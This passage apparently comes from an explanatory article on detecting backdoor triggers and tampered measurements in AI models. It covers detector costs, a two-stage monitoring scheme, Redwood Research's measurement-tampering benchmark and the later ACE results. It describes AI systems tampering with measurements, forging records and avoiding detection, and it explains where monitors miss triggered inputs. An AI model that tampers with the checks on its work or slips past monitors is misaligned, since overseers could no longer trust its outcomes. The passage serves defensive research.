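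The new detector needs few trusted examples and tolerates some contamination. In one test on images, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. In another, the averaging version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when triggered images made up 5 percent of the trusted set. This is encouraging because people may not be able to guarantee that a trusted set is free of tampering.

The method's main disadvantage is that it is slow. On an H100, a processor for AI work, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Checking a million prompts at 12 seconds each would take one processor about 139 days. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running a fast activation-based monitor with a low threshold, then passing only the inputs it flags to the slower method.

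This would work well for the simple tag, but an anomaly that the faster monitor misses never reaches the slower method. On the occupation trigger, where its AUROC is 0.554, a Mahalanobis monitor would have to pass on about 93 percent of normal prompts to catch 95 percent of triggered ones, again assuming bell curves of equal width. The arrangement would therefore save almost no time in the case where the slower method is most useful.

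### Measurements that look right

A backdoor changes what a model does, but in the diamond case the model's prediction is correct with or without tampering. In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built the first benchmark for detecting tampered measurements.

Each example has several measurements and a true outcome. On the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set is harder and more varied, and it includes fake positives, in which every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. A detector has to distinguish these from real positives without ever seeing the true outcomes. The benchmark has four tasks:

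| Task | True outcome | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there after some Python code runs | Shine, hardness and the vault's printed contents | The code leaves a hard rock behind or rewrites the checks |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story earns its target profit | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges records or sets up a fake website |
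| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three traits that editing adds when it does | Edits made for other reasons add similar traits |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of test cases | A wrong program happens to pass every test |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of turning it into a detector. The most successful, "probing for evidence of tampering", uses failed attempts at tampering, in which the measurements conflict. For example, if the vault looks shiny but its contents don't include a diamond, someone has probably interfered. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, and hoped it would also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree.

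Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the model to predict whether all the measurements look good, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they do. This is meant to make the model link the prediction to the diamond and never learn to link it to tampering.

On the diamond task, with a model of 350 million parameters, the evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and exclusion fine-tuning had one of 0.89. The researchers doubt that exclusion fine-tuning worked for the intended reason, because a simpler version did about as well.

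None of the techniques was a density model of normal activations. The closest was the "dirtiness" probe, which scored 0.91 on the diamond task. It learns to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real and fake, so its score rises with a ratio of two densities:

$$\frac{p(\text{activations}\mid\text{untrusted, all measurements good})}{p(\text{activations}\mid\text{trusted, all measurements good})}.$$

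Because this is a ratio, a change of coordinates does not affect it, but the numerator requires a set of untrusted inputs that already includes tampering. In the diamond training data, a fifth of the untrusted positives were fake. The probe also gives high scores to real positives that differ from the trusted set, so it works only if the fakes differ even more. Roger and colleagues stress that a detector should not flag a real positive just because it is outside the trusted distribution.

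The stories task tests this. In many of the untrusted stories, the AI earns its profit by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. A probe trained only on the trusted set had an AUROC well below 0.5 on this task, so some feature that indicated success in the trusted set indicated failure in the untrusted set. The evidence probe did best, but it scored far below a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was near-perfect. The evidence probe also beat the simple baselines on the text properties task. On the function correctness task, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

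The evidence probe needs strong evidence left behind by failed tampering, and neither of those last two tasks contains any. An AI system skilled enough never to fail at tampering would also leave none. The researchers' post on the benchmark, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, describes the probe as likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

Later work reported higher scores but did not settle this question. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated two of the tasks and obtained AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamond and 0.961 on the stories with the evidence probe. They give the earlier figures as 0.95 and 0.86 but caution against comparing the two sets directly because the underlying models may have differed.

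The paper's own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted set and disagree confidently on some untrusted inputs. One classifier can then come to represent "the diamond is there" and the other "the measurements look good". This resembles Christiano's search for part of an explanation that holds on the trusted set but fails on a new input. On the diamond task, ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe without using conflicts between individual measurements, so it could help against a system that leaves no failed attempts behind. On the stories, it did worse than the probe but much better than the simple baselines.

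The benchmark is easier than the real problem. The diamond test set leaves out cases where someone interfered with a measurement but the diamond was safe anyway. Its fake positives come from human-written templates, not from an AI system trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues also used fixed datasets, so nothing adapted to the detectors. They expect their simple techniques to fail in some important cases. None of the studies cited here tests such a detector on a deployed system.
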